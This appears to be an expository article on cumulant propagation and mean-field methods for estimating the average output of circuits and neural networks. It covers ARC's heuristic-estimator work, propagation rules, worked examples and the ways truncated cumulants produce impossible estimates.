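# Cumulant propagation and mean-field methods for estimating what a circuit or neural network outputs on average

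## Estimating an average without running samples

Cumulant propagation and mean-field methods estimate a computation's average output from a description of the computation. The computation $C$ may be a logic circuit, a sequence of additions and multiplications, or a neural network. Its input $z$ is drawn at random from a known distribution, and its expected output is written $\mathbb{E}[C(z)]$. When the output is always 0 or 1, this is the probability of a 1. Finding the expected output exactly usually takes too much computation. A circuit with 100 input bits has $2^{100}$ possible inputs, and nobody knows a general way to average over them without exponential work.

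Most people estimate the average output of a circuit or neural network by running it on randomly selected inputs and taking the mean. Propagation methods instead start from a short summary of the input distribution, such as the mean of each input and the covariance of each pair, and work out how each step of the computation changes that summary. The summary leaves out most of the possible dependencies among intermediate values, and the methods treat the missing terms as zero. Physicists make a similar approximation in mean-field theory, where they model each particle as responding to the average of the others rather than to their actual states.

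### Circuits and networks

A boolean circuit is an ordered list of nodes, each with the value 0 or 1. Some nodes copy an input bit. Every other node is a gate that applies an operation such as AND, OR or XOR (which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1) to two earlier nodes, and the last node is the output. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed such circuits as a test bed. The task is to estimate, given the wiring, the probability that the output is 1 when the input bits are independent fair coin flips. They regard estimating how often a logical formula holds as a natural extension of checking whether it is a tautology, meaning that it holds for every setting of its variables.

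An arithmetic circuit has the same layout with real numbers in place of bits. Its nodes are inputs, constants, sum gates and product gates, so its output is a polynomial in the inputs. A boolean circuit can be rewritten in this form because, when $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, AND is $xy$, OR is $x+y-xy$ and XOR is $x+y-2xy$. Rules for sums and products therefore cover both kinds of circuit.

A multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, alternates two steps: it multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed activation function $\phi$ to each coordinate separately. With $L$ hidden layers,

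$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The matrix steps consist of sums and multiplications by constants, which are easy to handle. The activation function is the hard part, since ReLU is not a polynomial. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take networks in which every layer has the same width $n$ and the inputs are independent standard normal variables (Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1). They draw the weights at random, but their procedure receives one particular set of weights and has to estimate the average output of that one network.

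### The baseline: Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling draws $N$ independent inputs, runs the computation on each and averages the results. If a single run has variance $\sigma^2$, the average has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/N$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the variance-normalized error, which for sampling is exactly $1/N$. Wu and colleagues report their results in this unit. A method with a variance-normalized error of 0.001 is as accurate as averaging a thousand samples.

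Sampling is a hard baseline to beat. The $1/N$ rate holds however many inputs the computation has and however complicated its structure is, and it doesn't depend on the analyst noticing every relevant feature of that structure. Christiano and colleagues concede that seeing 1,000 random inputs all give a 1 is much more convincing than any heuristic argument that the output is nearly always 1. But the estimate improves slowly, since halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. For a perceptron of width $n$ and fixed depth, each run takes on the order of $n^2$ operations.

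Sampling estimates the probability of rare events poorly. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 with a small probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. One run has variance $p(1-p)$, so averaging $N$ runs gives a mean squared error of about $p/N$. Answering 0 without looking at the circuit gives a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller once $p$ falls below about $1/N$. When $p$ is well below $1/N$, nearly every batch of $N$ runs contains no event and gives an estimate of 0, and the occasional batch with one event gives $1/N$, which is far too high. Wu and colleagues observe the same crossover in their experiments, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a plain-language account of that work, calls sampling "essentially useless" for probabilities well below $1/N$. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, the research organization behind both papers.) Telling a probability of $2^{-256}$ from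 one of $2^{-512}$ would take about $2^{256}$ samples.

Knowledge of the wiring can get around this. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If an analyst can establish from the structure of the system that the conditions are independent, the answer is the product, $10^{-18}$. Sampling the detector's output would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs to find that number, against the roughly three million that ARC allows for estimating the three conditions separately. (Three million is optimistic, since a million runs would turn up about one instance of each condition, but a hundred times as many would still be a trivial cost by comparison.)

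### The presumption of independence

All of that saving depends on the three conditions being independent. In a real circuit or network nobody has usually established any such thing, and most pairs of intermediate values have some relation that nobody has worked out. The presumption of independence is a rule for carrying on anyway: when nothing is known about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, guess

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

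The argument for this default is that, without any information, there is no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one. Number theorists have long reasoned this way, and the mathematician Terence Tao stated the rule in nearly the same form in 2012. Christiano and colleagues do not claim the idea as their own.

Their main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ such pairs up to $N$. Together, the known corrections raise this by about 30%. The most important is that if $x$ is a prime above 2, then $x+2$ is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The corrected estimate agrees with actual counts, although no one has proved even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

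The same argument applied to $x$ and $x+1$ also gives $N/(\ln N)^2$ prime pairs, but 2 and 3 are the only pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. This can't be seen from the first calculation. The guess was reasonable until someone noticed the relation between $x$ and $x+1$, but can't be defended now.

The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 is in effect a large boolean circuit with 256 output bits, designed so that its outputs look random. We can estimate the chance that some 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. If we treat the inputs to every operation as independent, essentially every intermediate bit behaves like a fair coin flip, so a given input produces all zeros with probability $2^{-256}$. If we also treat the $2^{256}$ possible inputs as independent of one another, the chance that at least one produces all zeros is about $1-1/e$, or 63%. Feasible sampling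 could not produce this estimate, but it could still turn out to be wrong if a cryptographer found structure in the function.

### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator is a systematic procedure for making guesses of this kind. It takes a formally specified quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments, and returns one number, its best guess at $Y$ given those arguments. An argument might be a proof, a calculation of one part of $Y$, or a list of correlations to keep track of. With no arguments, the estimator still returns a default guess, whereas a proof checker needs a complete proof before it can return a verdict. ARC illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Before any calculation, the sensible guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, which raises the guess to 90.5, and that of $\sqrt{102}$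 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. The estimate can always change, because each argument covers only part of the structure and a later one may reveal a dependence that the earlier ones left out. A revision can also make the estimate worse. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with no visible bias, the first guess at their sum is 0, and a proof that $A=1$ raises it to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so a valid argument has moved the guess further from the true value.

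This definition is meant to cover estimates that follow from how the computation is defined, rather than inferences from observed outputs, although read literally it also admits Monte Carlo sampling. ARC now calls the first kind of estimate mechanistic. The boundary is informal, but an example from ARC makes it fairly clear. Suppose a rough argument puts the average output of a function on $n$ bits at 0, and a check of 100 inputs gives a 1 every time. A sampler concludes that the average is 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator returns $100/2^n$, because nothing in the structure so far connects those 100 inputs to the rest. That would be a perverse bet about the function, but the purpose is to make the explanation explicit, since the estimate can reach 1 only when someone supplies the reason why the outputs are 1.

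Christiano and colleagues posed the general problem at ARC in 2022, which is to find an estimator that accepts good arguments of this type without also accepting spurious ones. They listed six properties it should have but knew of no estimator with all six. Their motive was the safety of machine learning systems. They wanted to address failures that testing might miss because they are too rare or occur only on inputs that nobody can yet sample, and to learn why a model gives the answer it gives. Their example is a model that predicts a smiling face on camera, either because it predicts a smiling person in the room or because it predicts that somebody will tamper with the camera. Sampling doesn't help explain a model's answer, because it gives the same estimate for a readable circuit as for one whose workings someone has deliberately scrambled. Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, an outside summary,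 places heuristic arguments between interpretability research and formal verification, because a machine could check them without any human understanding them and they might be much easier to find than proofs. Christiano and colleagues warn that neither safety application is straightforward.

### Cumulants

For two variables, the presumption of independence means setting an unknown covariance to zero. The right guess is less obvious when some of the dependence is known. For example, an analyst might know the means of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ and all three covariances, and need a guess for $\mathbb{E}[XYZ]$. Multiplying the three means would ignore the covariances.

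Cumulants supply a way to use them. The joint cumulant $\kappa(X_1,\ldots,X_n)$ is the part of the joint moment $\mathbb{E}[X_1\cdots X_n]$ that relationships among fewer of the variables do not account for. The definition is the partition formula,

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1 X_2\cdots X_n] = \sum_{\pi}\;\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa(X_i : i\in S),$$

where $\pi$ runs over every way of splitting the $n$ variables into non-empty groups. One of these splittings puts all the variables into a single group and contributes $\kappa(X_1,\ldots,X_n)$ itself. All the others involve only cumulants of lower order, so one can solve for the new cumulant at each order in turn. For orders 1 to 3 this gives

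$$\kappa(X)=\mathbb{E}[X],$$

$$\kappa(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}[XY]-\mathbb{E}[X]\mathbb{E}[Y]=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

and, with $\mu_X$, $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_Z$ for the three means,

$$\kappa(X,Y,Z)=\mathbb{E}[XYZ]-\mu_X\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)-\mu_Y\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)-\mu_Z\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)-\mu_X\mu_Y\mu_Z.$$

Three variables have 5 splittings, four have 15 and ten have 115,975, so the bookkeeping gets heavy quickly.

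Equivalently, the cumulant $\kappa(X_1,\ldots,X_n)$ is the coefficient of $t_1t_2\cdots t_n$ in the power series of $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(t_1X_1+\cdots+t_nX_n)]$. If the variables fall into two groups that are independent of each other, the expectation factors into one piece for each group, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. No term in that sum contains $t$'s from both groups, so every cumulant that mixes the groups is zero. For bounded variables the converse also holds. The groups are independent if the mixed cumulants of every order are zero, including those in which a variable appears more than once. Zero covariance alone does not establish independence.

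For jointly Gaussian variables the same logarithm equals

$$\sum_i t_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i] + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}t_it_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j).$$

A Gaussian's cumulant generating function has no terms of degree 3 or more, so all its cumulants above order 2 are zero. Cumulants of order 3 and higher therefore measure how far a distribution is from a Gaussian with the same means and covariances.

More generally, the default is to set any unknown cumulant to zero. When the means and covariances of three variables are known, this gives the same guess for $\mathbb{E}[XYZ]$ as treating them as jointly Gaussian. Christiano and colleagues do not think this guess is right in general, but they think it is better than nothing and see no obvious way to improve it. Cumulant propagation applies this default at every gate or layer, up to a chosen order.

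A circuit small enough to check by hand shows how much each order of cumulant can contribute. Its inputs are three independent fair bits $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its gates are $X = a\text{ AND }b$, $Y = b\text{ AND }c$ and $Z = a\text{ AND }c$. The output is 1 when all three gates are 1, so its average is $\mathbb{E}[XYZ]$. This happens only when $a=b=c=1$, so the true average is 1/8. Each gate has mean 1/4. Any two gates are both 1 with probability 1/8, so each pair has covariance $1/8-1/16=1/16$. The means alone give an estimate of $(1/4)^3=1/64$. The covariances add three terms of $(1/16)(1/4)=1/64$ each, which brings the estimate to 1/16. The remaining 1/16 is the third cumulant of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$.

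| Cumulants kept | Estimate | Variance-normalized error | Equivalent number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 1/64 | 7/64 | about 9 |
| Orders 1 and 2 | 1/16 | 1/28 | 28 |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 1/8 | 0 | exact |

Using only the means gives one eighth of the true value, because the gates share inputs and tend to be 1 together. Adding the covariances raises the estimate to half the true value. The third cumulant contributes the other half, so for this circuit, stopping at any order before the last leaves a significant error.

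## Rules for carrying means, covariances and higher cumulants through a circuit

We can find the cumulants of the three AND gates above by listing all eight inputs. A large circuit has too many possible inputs to list, so we have to compute the cumulants from its wiring. Christiano and colleagues give rules for this in Appendix D of their 2022 paper. They worked with arithmetic circuits, which they considered simpler than boolean ones, and assumed that the inputs $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ are independent standard normal variables. The method goes through the nodes $x_1,\ldots,x_m$ in order and computes the cumulants of each new node from those of earlier nodes.

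### Means

Mean propagation keeps one number per node, an estimate $\mu_k$ of its mean. A constant's mean is the constant itself, and an input's mean is 0. For a gate $x_k$ that takes $x_a$ and $x_b$ as its inputs, the rules are

$$\mu_k=\mu_a+\mu_b \quad\text{(sum)},\qquad \mu_k=\mu_a\mu_b\quad\text{(product)}.$$

The sum rule is exact if the two incoming means are exact, because expectations add whether or not the variables are independent. The product rule relies on the presumption of independence, and all of the error comes from it. It can fail at the first gate. If $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the rule estimates the mean of $z\cdot z$ as $0\cdot 0=0$, but the true mean is 1.

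Boolean circuits have the same kind of rules. If the inputs to a gate are 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the output is assigned probability $pq$ for an AND gate and $1-(1-p)(1-q)$ for an OR gate. Christiano and colleagues give a small circuit that ends in an XOR of two AND gates, each with probability 3/8. The rules give an output probability of 30/64, or about 0.47. But the two AND gates share an input and usually agree. The output is 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, so the true probability is 0.25.

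Christiano and colleagues call mean propagation "better than nothing", meaning that it should usually beat answering 0 for every circuit. They could not turn this into a formal claim, and mean propagation does worse than answering 0 on some circuits. For example, the average of $z^2-1$ is 0, but mean propagation gives $-1$.

Wu and colleagues use the name "mean propagation" for a neural network procedure that also tracks the average variance in each layer, so their results provide little evidence about the version described here.

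### Covariances

Covariance propagation also keeps a variance $\sigma_{kk}$ for each node and a covariance $\sigma_{jk}$ for each pair. The rules for a sum gate are still exact:

$$\sigma_{jk}=\sigma_{ja}+\sigma_{jb},\qquad \sigma_{kk}=\sigma_{aa}+2\sigma_{ab}+\sigma_{bb}.$$

The mean of a product is now exact too, provided that the incoming numbers are right, since the definition of covariance gives

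$$\mu_k=\mu_a\mu_b+\sigma_{ab}.$$

Covariance propagation gives the correct mean for the paper's first example, $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$. The two factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation gives 0. Both factors contain $z_2$, so their covariance is $\mathrm{Cov}(z_2,z_2)=1$, and covariance propagation gives $0\cdot1+1=1$. Multiplying out the brackets confirms this, because the only term with a non-zero mean is $z_2^2$, whose mean is 1. Covariance propagation also gives the correct mean for any circuit that adds up products of two factors, where each factor is a sum of inputs and constants.

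The difficulty starts when a circuit multiplies something that is already a product. The covariance of $x_ax_b$ with some other node $x_j$ involves three variables, and the exact formula is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_ax_b,x_j)=\sigma_{ja}\mu_b+\sigma_{jb}\mu_a+\kappa(x_a,x_b,x_j).$$

Nobody has kept track of the third cumulant. Christiano and colleagues fill the gap by treating the three variables as jointly Gaussian, which makes that cumulant zero and leaves

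$$\sigma_{jk}=\sigma_{ja}\mu_b+\sigma_{jb}\mu_a.$$

The variance of the product involves a fourth moment, $\mathbb{E}[x_a^2x_b^2]$. For four Gaussian variables with mean zero, *Cumulants of products of Normally distributed random variables* (2015) gives the standard formula for the average of their product. There are three ways to split four variables into two pairs. Each way contributes the product of its two covariances, and the average is the sum of the three contributions. When the four variables are $x_a$, $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_b$, the sum is $\sigma_{aa}\sigma_{bb}+2\sigma_{ab}^2$. Subtracting the squared mean, $\sigma_{ab}^2$, gives the variance. When the means are not zero, three more terms appear:

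$$\sigma_{kk}=\sigma_{aa}\sigma_{bb}+\sigma_{ab}^2+2\sigma_{ab}\mu_a\mu_b+\sigma_{aa}\mu_b^2+\sigma_{bb}\mu_a^2.$$

The main justification for the Gaussian assumption is that the Gaussian has the maximum entropy of all distributions with the given means and covariances, so choosing it assumes as little as possible beyond them. Christiano and colleagues also point out that if the variables aren't jointly Gaussian, it isn't obvious in which direction they would deviate.

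Both arguments suit an analyst who knows only the means and covariances. The wiring often provides more information. For example, if $y=z\cdot z$, then $y$ is never negative, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance (1 and 2) is negative about 24% of the time.

### The general product rule

The same approach works at any order. Let $R$ be any list of other nodes. Cumulants add across a sum gate, so $\kappa(x_a+x_b,R)=\kappa(x_a,R)+\kappa(x_b,R)$. A constant affects only the mean, and every higher cumulant that includes a constant is zero. For a product gate,

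$$\kappa(x_ax_b,R)=\kappa(x_a,x_b,R)+\sum_{S\subseteq R}\kappa(x_a,S)\,\kappa(x_b,R\setminus S).$$

The sum runs over every way of dividing $R$ into two parts, either of which may be empty. The rule follows from the partition formula. The product $x_ax_b$ counts as one variable on the left but as two on the right, where $x_a$ and $x_b$ fall either into the same group (the first term) or into two different groups that divide $R$ between them (the sum). When $R$ is empty, this is the rule for the mean of a product, and when $R$ is the single node $x_j$, it is the exact covariance formula above.

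The product rule is an identity, so it introduces no error itself, but its first term contains one more variable than its left-hand side. If the analyst tracks cumulants only up to order $K$, an order-$K$ cumulant of a product therefore depends on an order-$(K+1)$ cumulant of its factors, which is set to zero by default. Choosing $K$ to be at least the degree of the output polynomial makes the final mean exact, because replacing a product by its factors never raises the total degree. But the required $K$ can be very large, since ten successive squarings produce a polynomial of degree 1,024.

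Christiano and colleagues present the procedure as Algorithm 1. It takes a circuit and a tracked set, which lists the groups of nodes whose cumulants the algorithm will compute. A group may contain the same node more than once.

1. Within each group, put the latest node first. Then sort the groups in dictionary order, so that every cumulant is ready before a later calculation needs it.
2. Take the groups in turn. In each one, replace the first node by its definition (constant, input, sum or product) and apply the matching rule.
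3. Whenever a rule needs a group outside the tracked set, use zero.
4. Return the order-1 cumulant of the last node.

The product rule in Algorithm 1 of the paper needs a correction before use. The sum has $x_a$ in both factors, but the second should be $x_b$. As printed, the rule gives 4 for the product of the constants 2 and 3. *Global asymptotics for β-Krawtchouk corners processes via multi-level loop equations* (2024), a probability paper unrelated to circuits, has the correct version in its appendix on cumulants. The pseudocode also tests $N$, the number of tracked groups, in two places where it should test the size of the current group.

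A different input distribution changes only the starting values. A standard normal input has variance 1, and its other cumulants are all 0. A fair bit has mean 1/2, variance 1/4, third cumulant 0 and fourth cumulant $-1/8$.

### A worked example: the average of $z^6$

For a standard normal $z$, the true average of $z^6$ is 15. A circuit can compute $z^6$ with three product gates, $y=z\cdot z$, $w=y\cdot y$ and $v=y\cdot w$. Mean propagation starts with $\mu_z=0$ and gives 0 at every gate.

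Covariance propagation goes as follows:

- For $y$, the mean is $0\cdot0+1=1$ and the variance is $1\cdot1+1^2=2$.
- For $w$, the mean is $1\cdot1+2=3$, and its covariance with $y$ is $2\cdot1+2\cdot1=4$.
- For $v$, the mean is $1\cdot3+4=7$.

The means of $y$ and $w$ are correct, but their covariance should be 12. The missing 8 is the third cumulant $\kappa(y,y,y)$, which the Gaussian assumption sets to zero. This cumulant measures skewness, and $y=z^2$ is very skewed because most of its values are close to 0 and a few are large.

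A formula in *Long time justification of wave turbulence theory* (2023) gives a second way to find the 8. It writes the joint cumulant of several products as a sum over the ways of splitting all their factors into groups, leaving out any split that separates some of the products from the rest. Here the products are three copies of $z\cdot z$, with six factors in all. Only groups of two contribute, because a standard normal variable has no other non-zero cumulants. There are 15 ways to pair six factors. One pairs the two factors within each product, and six pair the factors within one product and link the other two products to each other. The remaining eight link all three products and contribute 1 each, so the third cumulant is 8.

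The same count also splits the true average by order:

$$\mathbb{E}[y^3]=\mu_y^3+3\mu_y\sigma_{yy}+\kappa(y,y,y)=1+6+8=15.$$

The estimate of 7 is well below the true mean of 15, but sampling is also inaccurate for this function. A single sample has a variance of 10,170, because rare large values of $z$ have very large sixth powers. The estimate of 7 is as accurate as an average of about 159 samples, and the estimate of 0 is as accurate as an average of about 45.

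### Variables that appear twice

Christiano and colleagues present Algorithm 1 as a generalization of covariance propagation. One would expect the two to agree when the tracked set contains every single node and every pair, but they already disagree on $z\cdot z$. With $y=z\cdot z$, the general product rule gives

$$\kappa(y,y)=\kappa(z,z,y)+2\,\kappa(z)\,\kappa(z,y).$$

The second term is zero because $z$ has mean zero. The first term has three variables, so it is outside the tracked set and Algorithm 1 replaces it with zero. The estimated variance of $y$ is then 0, but the Gaussian rule correctly gives 2.

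The lost term contained no new information about $z$, because $y=z\cdot z$ and applying the product rule again gives $\kappa(z,z,y)=2\kappa(z,z)^2=2$. The Gaussian variance formula in effect expands both copies of $y$ at once, so it never needs $\kappa(z,z,y)$. Algorithm 1 expands one copy at a time and discards that cumulant. For the same reason, finding $\kappa(y,y,y)$ requires the fourth-order cumulant $\kappa(y,y,z,z)$.

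This affects the whole calculation for $z^6$. The table below shows the results of Algorithm 1 with a corrected product rule when it tracks every group up to a given order.

| Highest order tracked | Mean of $y$ | Variance of $y$ | Third cumulant of $y$ | Estimate of $\mathbb{E}[z^6]$ | Equivalent number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | not tracked | not tracked | 0 | about 45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | not tracked | 1 | about 52 |
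| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 | about 159 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 15 | exact |

Algorithm 1 needs order 3 to match what the Gaussian covariance rules achieve at order 2, so the meaning of "order-2 estimate" depends on how the procedure treats repeated variables.

A related weakness of the Gaussian rules is that their estimates can depend on how a circuit is written, even when the function it computes is the same. Suppose that a circuit computes $z\cdot z$ at two separate gates, $y$ and $y'$. The two are always equal, so their covariance is 2. But the rule for pairs of different nodes gives a covariance of $\sigma_{yz}\mu_z+\sigma_{yz}\mu_z=0$. The estimated mean of $y\cdot y'$ is then 1, while that of $y\cdot y$ is 3, although both compute $z^4$.

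Wu and colleagues also had to deal with repeated variables in neural networks. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically small, but a neuron's covariance with itself is not, so errors in the repeated terms don't shrink as the network gets wider. They handle those terms separately, using what they call power cumulants.

### Tracking only some of the correlations

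Tracking every cumulant soon requires a lot of computation. A circuit with 1,000 nodes has 500,500 variances and covariances, which a computer can easily handle, but about 42 billion fourth-order cumulants. Most of these may be close to zero, so the sparse version of the method computes only the cumulants in a chosen tracked set and treats all the others as zero.

With a heuristic estimator, the tracked set is the argument that someone supplies. For $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$, a sufficient argument is a chain of three pairs:

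$$(z_2,z_2)\;\to\;(1+z_2,\;z_2)\;\to\;(1+z_2,\;z_1+z_2).$$

The circuit has six nodes and 21 possible pairs, including each node with itself. The covariances of these three pairs are enough to give the correct answer of 1 when the gate for $z_1+z_2$ comes after the gate for $1+z_2$. If any of the three is missing, the estimate goes back to 0, because each covariance in the chain is computed from the one before it.

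When people supply several tracked sets, the estimator uses their union rather than averaging their separate estimates. Suppose one person supplies the first two pairs in this chain and another supplies the third. Each set alone gives an estimate of 0, but together they give 1. This is convenient because no one person has to find the whole chain. It also means that an argument that doesn't change the estimate on its own may change it when combined with others.

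The $z^6$ circuit needs a longer list. A sufficient tracked set for Algorithm 1 contains nine groups,

$$(z,z),\;(y),\;(y,z,z),\;(y,y),\;(y,y,z,z),\;(y,y,y),\;(w),\;(w,y),\;(v),$$

out of the 69 possible groups of up to four nodes. Their cumulants, in that order, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 3, 12 and 15.

Full covariance propagation takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes, while the sparse version takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of pairs in the union. As the union grows to include every pair, the sparse estimate approaches the full one, at a rate that depends on the circuit and on how well the pairs are chosen.

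For higher cumulants, the time saved can be much larger. As written, Algorithm 1 goes through every two-way split of the other variables in a group, and a group of size $r$ has $2^{r-1}$ such splits. Most of those terms are zero when the tracked set is small. Christiano and colleagues say that skipping them can reduce the total time to roughly the square of the number of tracked groups. If a circuit depends on a few cumulants of very high order, this can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial.

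The paper gives no general method for finding the right groups. A bad choice can produce impossible estimates, such as a negative average for a squared quantity.

### Does a higher order give a better estimate?

Christiano and colleagues say they tried covariance propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and found its estimates often much more reasonable than those from means alone. They also say that tracking higher cumulants continued to improve the estimates, though it took more computation. But the 2022 paper reports no experiments, so readers have no error figures to check and cannot tell which circuits the claim covers. Christiano and colleagues offered the method mainly as a concrete illustration of what a heuristic argument could look like, and did not argue that it was powerful enough for realistic problems.

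Tracking higher-order cumulants is not guaranteed to improve an estimate, and it is easy to construct circuits for which covariance propagation does worse than no estimate at all. One such circuit, adapted from the example above, computes $z^6-15z^2$, whose true average is $15-15=0$. Mean propagation also gives 0, but only because its errors in the two terms cancel. Covariance propagation gets the second term right but estimates the first as 7 instead of 15, so its answer is $7-15=-8$. With Algorithm 1, the estimates at orders 1 to 4 are 0, $-14$, $-8$ and 0.

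Someone could try to prove that a higher order improves the estimates on average over some random collection of circuits. Christiano and colleagues were wary of this because the result would be specific to that collection and might not apply to any realistic circuit. Wu and colleagues later tried this approach for random neural networks, and even there a higher order sometimes made the estimates worse when the network was narrow.

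## When the estimates are impossible: negative squares and probabilities outside 0 to 1

Cumulant propagation can give a negative estimate for the average of a square, or a probability below 0 or above 1. Such an estimate must be wrong, whatever the circuit. Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator to have six properties, and they think cumulant propagation lacks only the one they call respect for proofs. This property requires that once someone has supplied a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is never negative, whatever other arguments people add.

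### Missing covariances

Suppose that $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.9, and so is that of $Y$ and $Z$, but nobody has computed the covariance of $X$ and $Z$. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-2Y+Z)^2]=6-4(0.9)-4(0.9)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=-1.2+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z).$$

Sparse covariance propagation sets the missing covariance to 0, so its estimate is $-1.2$. But the two known covariances force the third to lie between 0.62 and 1, because if $X$ and $Z$ both follow $Y$ closely, they must also follow each other. The true average is therefore between 0.04 and 0.8.

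The error grows with the length of the chain. Take five variables $y_1,\ldots,y_5$ with variance 1, where neighbors have covariance 0.9 and the other covariances are missing. The estimated variance of $y_1-y_2+y_3-y_4+y_5$ is $-2.2$, because the five variances add 5 and the four known covariances subtract $2\cdot4\cdot0.9=7.2$. For a chain of $m$ variables, the estimate is $1.8-0.8m$, or about $-798$ when $m$ is 1,000.

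### Impossible probabilities

A boolean circuit can go wrong in the same way even when we know every covariance. Let $a$ and $b$ be fair bits, and let the gates be $X=a$ AND $b$, $Y=a$ AND (NOT $b$), and $Z=$ (NOT $a$) AND $b$. No two of these gates can be 1 at the same time, so the probability that all three are 1 is 0. Each gate has mean 1/4 and each pair has covariance $-1/16$. If we set the third cumulant to zero, the estimate is

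$$\mathbb{E}[XYZ]\approx\left(\tfrac14\right)^3+3\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\left(-\tfrac1{16}\right)=-\tfrac1{32}.$$

The opposite event, that at least one gate is 0, then has an estimated probability of 33/32.

Christiano and colleagues say that cumulant propagation often produces values outside the range 0 to 1 for boolean circuits, and they believe this failure is closely connected to negative squares. If a quantity $B$ is always 0 or 1, then $B=B^2$ and $1-B=(1-B)^2$, so an estimated probability below 0 or above 1 implies a negative estimate for the average of one of these squares.

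### A missing sixth cumulant

Keeping more cumulants of a single variable doesn't prevent the problem either. Suppose that $X$ has mean 0, variance 1, third cumulant 0, fourth cumulant 100 and fifth cumulant 0, and that nobody has computed the sixth. By the partition formula, $\mathbb{E}[X^4]=100+3=103$. Setting the sixth cumulant to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[X^6]=15\cdot100+15=1{,}515$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[(100X-X^3)^2]=10{,}000-200\cdot103+1{,}515=-9{,}085.$$

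The 2022 paper prints $-8{,}485$ because it uses the fourth cumulant, 100, in place of the fourth moment, 103.

Here too, the known cumulants rule out the default. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[X^4]^2\le\mathbb{E}[X^2]\,\mathbb{E}[X^6]$, so the sixth moment is at least $103^2=10{,}609$ and the sixth cumulant is at least 9,094. One variable with the five known cumulants is nonzero with probability 1/103, in which case it is equally likely to be $\sqrt{103}$ or $-\sqrt{103}$. Its sixth cumulant is exactly 9,094.

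### Marcinkiewicz's theorem

In 1939 Józef Marcinkiewicz proved a theorem that explains why this is a general problem above order 2. The cumulants of $X$ are, up to known factors, the power series coefficients of the logarithm of its characteristic function $\varphi(t)=\mathbb{E}[e^{itX}]$. Marcinkiewicz showed that if this logarithm is a polynomial, its degree is at most 2. A variable with only finitely many non-zero cumulants is therefore either Gaussian or constant. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that this last step needs an extra argument, because a function whose power series has finitely many terms is not always a polynomial. But with finitely many non-zero cumulants, the moments grow slowly enough to rule out the exceptions.

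The variable with fourth cumulant 100 shows why the theorem holds. If all its cumulants after the fourth were zero, its characteristic function would be

$$\varphi(t)=\exp\left(-\tfrac12t^2+\tfrac{100}{24}t^4\right),$$

which is about 39 at $t=1$. But $e^{itX}$ always has absolute value 1, so its average cannot have an absolute value of 39. A negative fourth cumulant fails for another reason. It would make $\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}]$ fall toward 0 for large real $s$, but this average is at least 1 for any variable with mean 0. Other highest orders lead to similar contradictions at suitable complex values of $t$.

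This objection doesn't apply to covariance propagation as long as its covariances are consistent with one another, because some Gaussian then has those means and covariances. If a method tracks cumulants to order 3 or above and any cumulant beyond order 2 is non-zero, no distribution has the tracked cumulants and zeros for all the others. Some physicists stop at order 2 for this reason. *Quantum and classical correlations in open quantum-spin lattices via truncated-cumulant trajectories* (2022) does this and reports no unphysical results, although its authors knew of no version of the theorem for spins.

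A truncation that describes no real distribution can still give an accurate average, as long as the omitted cumulants have little effect on that average, even if they aren't zero. In the earlier $z^6$ example, every cumulant of $y=z^2$ is nonzero, but $\mathbb{E}[y^3]$ depends only on the first three, so dropping the rest causes no error. Marcinkiewicz's theorem also gives no information about how large the omitted cumulants are, a limitation that *Testing noisy linear functions for sparsity* (2019) tries to address.

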